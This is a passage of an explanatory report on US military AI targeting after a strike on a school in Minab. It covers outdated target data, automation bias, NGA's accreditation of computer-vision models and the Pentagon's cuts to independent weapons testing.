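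By their account, Central Command officers worked out the coordinates from old DIA data that labelled the building as military. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, and that the school gained public entrances and a painted sports field. An analyst had reportedly raised doubts about the site as early as 2019, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, wrote that the analyst's note was in a tool with no link to the target database.

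Cohen's sources also alleged, more seriously, that databases had carried warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. An official defending the delay in the inquiry said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether MSS had identified the school as a target. The Washington Post could not establish that it had. A former senior official told the paper he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list, since the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades. Other officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined AI models and other software, and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Their view was preliminary, given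 less than two weeks after the strike, and they were part of the government under investigation.

The investigators were also examining NGA's work. When DIA's data on a target is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against NGA's imagery or data. The examination of NGA is therefore at least partly about ordinary imagery analysis, regardless of what its models did. It does not mean the investigators found fault with the agency's work.

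If these accounts are right, a more accurate detector would not by itself have saved the school. Even a perfect one would have found a building at those coordinates, and the error was in the entry about the building's use. Testing the computer vision alone would not have exposed that error, but testing the whole process might have. Testers could load MSS with targets whose entries are years out of date, then see whether a warning appears and whether anyone stops. Jack Shanahan told The Washington Post that getting "current and accurate data" into a model had been the biggest challenge since Maven's early days.

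AI could still have contributed indirectly. Three people familiar with the vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been reviewed again because of the campaign's speed and scale. If MSS made that pace possible, it may have made the mistake more likely. No public finding shows that it did, and analysts also fell behind on updating such databases before AI was in use. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, an error that involved outdated maps.

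### Whether people have time to judge

Critics of AI targeting worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An analyst who has confirmed 200 correct detections may check the next one less carefully. After the Minab strike, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued against relying solely on AI recommendations to choose targets.

The evidence from Maven on whether users defer to its algorithms is mixed. The soldiers who turned off failing algorithms were not deferring to them, but they had developers beside them and had helped build the system, while many of today's 100,000 users joined within the past year. GZERO Media reported Manson's warning that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

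Supporters reply that software gives people more time to think. Cukor said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, though it offers no measure of the quality of those decisions. The argument is sound, but the benefit depends on how commanders use the time. Suppose software cuts the work on each target from an hour to six minutes. A cell could spend the 54 minutes it saves checking that target, or it could take on ten times as many targets and have no extra time to check any of them. The Army's hope of 1,000 decisions an hour and officials' use of the number of targets struck to present the Iran campaign both suggest the second choice.

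The military also answers that people remain in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in March. As far as anyone has shown, that was true at Minab, where people approved the target and, if CNN's sources are right, commanders set aside warnings in the database. Automation bias would not explain setting the warnings aside, because that meant overriding the database. A human decision protects civilians only if the person has good information, has enough time and is willing to stop the strike.

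The Post could not establish who had approved the school as a target, though the targeting process should at least make clear who is responsible. DIA supplied the data, Central Command turned it into coordinates and was responsible for checking it, and NGA's imagery was available to help with the check, so each could blame another. MSS may make responsibility easier to trace in future strikes, since a digital approval process can record who confirmed a target, when, and what warnings were on the screen. Such a record would help outsiders only if the military let them see it.

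## How the agency accredits AI models, and the dispute over military testing

Eighteen months before the strike on the school in Minab, Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told reporters that the United States might have to apologise for a wrong identification. Whitworth, who had more than 35 years' experience, much of it in targeting, called telling combatants from non-combatants one of the hardest parts of targeting. Positive identification now depended partly on AI models, so NGA had to make sure the models were good, which it would do through a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM, pronounced "A-game") (Defense Writers Group transcript, 2024).

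### What accreditation involves

When it launched the pilot, NGA (2024) defined accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures", so reviewers look at how a team built and tested its model. The scheme covers computer vision models, not language models like those in MSS. It is open to the whole National System for Geospatial-Intelligence, the network of agencies and military units that produce or use GEOINT. Whitworth described several levels of maturity, each of which a model would have to pass before trying for the next. NGA would set the standards, but he had not yet settled who would do the scoring. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reports that he hoped the pilot would lead to common standards across the Pentagon.

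NGA already certifies human analysts, and Whitworth compared a model to an entry-level analyst who needs teaching. NGA quoted him as saying at a ceremony for the analysts' program that standards help the agency decentralise, because nobody has to stand over people as they identify objects. A common standard for models would similarly let NGA rely on software that others built, which matters more as the agency buys more of its AI. Markham said in May 2026 that NGA had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch.

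Whitworth (2025) announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that by May 2025 the agency had written criteria for a model card and accredited two models. NGA Maven used one, and another intelligence agency had developed the other. He promised to keep the process quick, unlike an "onerous authority-to-operate", the security approval software needs to run on government networks.

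A model card is a standard document that describes what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in 2019. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups and conditions, because a good average can hide poor results for one group or condition. For a model that finds missile launchers, a useful card would list the sensors and regions the training images came from, the cut-off score for counting a detection, and the rates of misses and false alarms in desert, forest and snow. NGA has not published its own criteria, so its cards may include more or less than this.

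In spring 2026 NGA opened a 90-day campaign to accredit companies' computer-vision models. It ran to 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that firms with accredited models could have an advantage in competing for government contracts. NGA does not appear to have announced how many companies took part or how many models passed.

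Much else about AGAIM is missing from the public record, including the names of the two accredited models, the pass marks, the test images and the number of models that failed. Whitworth also declined in 2024 to say how many models NGA had, so outsiders cannot tell what share of them is accredited. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the conditions in which a detector misses launchers would show an enemy how to hide them. It is harder to see how an enemy could use the number of models that failed.

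It is also unclear whether accreditation is compulsory. Whitworth would not say in 2024 whether NGA would require it of companies, but he expected to see an accredited model wherever a Defense Department or GEOINT system used AI to support a formal judgement about what an object was. Nine months later he was still inviting other organisations to seek accreditation, which suggests it was voluntary for them. If NGA favours accredited models when it awards contracts, companies may have little choice in practice.

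### Why a good score may not be enough

In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth compared NGA's task with that of the camera at an airport passport gate. The traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's picture, he said, while the object NGA is looking for fills about 0.02 per cent of a satellite's view, and somebody is often trying to hide it.

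Precision falls as the object gets rarer, and it can be very low over a large area. In a hypothetical collection of images containing 100,000 objects, 100 are launchers. A model finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900 objects, or 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are right, a precision of about 8 per cent, yet it has classified about 99 per cent of all the objects correctly. A model that never flagged anything would score 99.9 per cent on that second measure and find no launchers.

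Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent raises the share of flags that are correct to about 47 per cent. The table, also with invented numbers, shows how the improved model could perform on images outside its test set.

| Situation | Launchers found, of 100 | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| New region whose farm trucks look like launchers, 1% false alarms | 90 | 999 | 8% |
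| Snow hides most launchers | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Enemy sets out 200 decoys and 180 fool the model | 90 | 280 | 24% |

Whitworth expected adversaries to cause this kind of trouble and said they would confound both the training data and the models. He trusted analysts with decades of experience to notice the interference and have the model adjusted, but they could do so only if they saw the images soon enough.

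Whether any of these figures is acceptable depends on whether someone checks the flags. At a minute each, an analyst would need about 18 hours to check 1,089 flags and nearly 1,700 hours to check all 100,000 objects. Even the 8 per cent model would therefore save a great deal of work, but it would be dangerous to send its flags straight to a commander without that check.

### Reviewing a process and testing a model in use

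A reviewer with good records of the developers' methods can catch serious mistakes without running the model. The team may have tested on images that were also in the training set, had only a dozen examples of the most important launcher, or never tried the model on winter imagery. Any of these would make the test score untrustworthy.

Such a review also suits software that changes often, because a test result for one version may not hold for the next, but a team with sound methods will probably keep using them. NGA's GAMBLER system, for example, lets troops train a new model in the field in hours or days, Whitworth said in the same 2025 speech. NGA has not said whether a model keeps its accreditation after retraining.

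A process review cannot establish how the model performs in a place its developers never considered. Testing that requires running the model on new images from the region, with the sensors and analysts that will be used there, and counting the errors. Accreditation may include some such testing at the higher levels, but NGA's public definition does not mention it.

Accreditation means little unless it specifies what the model will be used for, because a detector good enough to count trucks in a port may be far too unreliable to support a strike. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*, Anna Rubinstein, NGA's first chief of responsible AI, pointed out that one model can have 100 uses and one use can draw on 100 models.

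NGA partly judges its own work, because it sets the AGAIM standards and has accredited a model that its own Maven program uses. It placed AGAIM under its first chief AI officer, Mark Munsell, who kept his existing job as head of data and digital innovation, according to NGA. Munsell was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Defense Daily's *NGA's Munsell Aligning CAIO Efforts Against Agency's AI Goals* reported that he called this his "strong hand" and responsible use and testing his "check hand". An outside tester has less to lose from a bad result, although insiders know the technology. Rubinstein, for example, had directed test and evaluation for Maven as a contractor.

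The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards agency, launched a different kind of testing program in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on hidden data so that nobody can train on the answers, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The first tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NGA could test models on secret military imagery in the same way, without releasing any of it.

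### Training, ethics principles and human review

NGA accredits models and separately trains the people who build and use them, through a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT). The course began in spring 2024 in two versions. Developers study requirements, data, models and deployment, then join an imaginary team that handles a troubled model over three rounds, each with a new complication. Everyone who takes the certification is asked to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. In June 2024 the course was compulsory only in Munsell's directorate, so many of the analysts who act on detections did not have to take it, though Rubinstein planned to give priority to staff who work most closely with AI.

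As both a Pentagon and an intelligence agency, NGA has two sets of ethics principles to follow. The Pentagon's principles grew out of a proposal by the Defense Innovation Board. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its own six in July 2020, which call for AI that is lawful, accountable, objective, centred on people, secure and grounded in science. A companion framework turns these six into questions for staff, such as who is accountable for a system, how they tested it and how they will track new versions. The framework sets no minimum standard for passing, so two agencies could answer every question and still accept very different error rates.

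NGA now issues some intelligence that nobody has reviewed, although human review is the safeguard that officials mention most. Whitworth said in June 2025 that the agency labels these products, which reach commanders and the president, "machine-generated GEOINT". The label also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. An NGA spokesperson would not release the label's full text.

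The label honestly discloses that no person checked a report, and it lets readers ask questions. But a commander also needs to know how often such reports are wrong, and it is not publicly known whether the label includes an error rate. Whitworth said that a model "may" need to accept a human double check in targeting, warning and navigation, which is weaker than always requiring one.

His successor, Lt. Gen. Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), she was finishing a framework to make NGA an "AI first organization", and said it would cover AI governance and be available very soon. No public version seems to have appeared. Its most important detail would be which decisions count as mattering most, because drawing a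 box around a truck in an image may look minor at NGA but turn out to be the first step towards a strike.

### Speed against independent testing

AGAIM is a small part of a larger dispute over how much testing military AI should have to pass. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, which does not fully behave as intended. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

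The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery and is not set by law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth named test and evaluation among the barriers the department would now treat as "operational risks", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. AGAIM appears to be agency policy rather than law, so the board could probably waive it for a Pentagon program.

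Supporters of moving quickly have a serious case. Emil Michael has argued that the department long used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Delay also harms people, because an analyst without a useful tool keeps missing things the tool would have found. The pressure to move quickly will grow, since the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to Bredenkamp (2026). Testing also struggles to keep up with software. At the 90-day pace of revision in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a model would be about four versions old by the end of a year-long test.

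That last point supports quicker tests, though not necessarily fewer. A tester with a hidden set of labelled images could run each new version through it in hours. Collecting and labelling the images is the slow part, and the military could do that in advance for places where it expects to fight.

Those who want more testing look to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 to oversee the testing of major weapons independently of the services that buy them. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that operational testing matters because it shows whether a weapon is useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications. Operational testing would also show whether a detector that does well on its developer's images is useful in combat. Program managers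 also have schedules and budgets to protect, so they have a reason to interpret ambiguous results favorably.

Hegseth cut the office in May 2025. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that it performed redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons and were not required by law. Its staff was to fall from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defense officials said the cuts could get weapons to troops faster but might remove critical independent oversight.

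The best evidence on the effects comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The report found that the changes had streamlined some processes, as Hegseth intended, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the programs that the office dropped from its oversight list include the Army's new assault aircraft, which is meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters. GAO examined weapons testing in general, so its findings do not show that any AI system went into use untested. But AI needs specialists and frequent retesting, so an office short of people and expertise is poorly equipped to oversee it.

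Congress has pushed cautiously in the other direction. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form a team by June 2026 to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team has until June 2027 to produce a common assessment framework. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this duty because it is in law. But the team belongs to the department whose models it will assess, so it will lack the independence critics want.

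The Pentagon could allow independent testing without publishing everything. For years, the operational test office has released a public annual report and kept sensitive findings in restricted versions for Congress and officials. A similar public report on Maven could disclose whether testers outside the program had tried its models in realistic conditions and how many of the models fell short, but omit the terrain and weather in which they fail.
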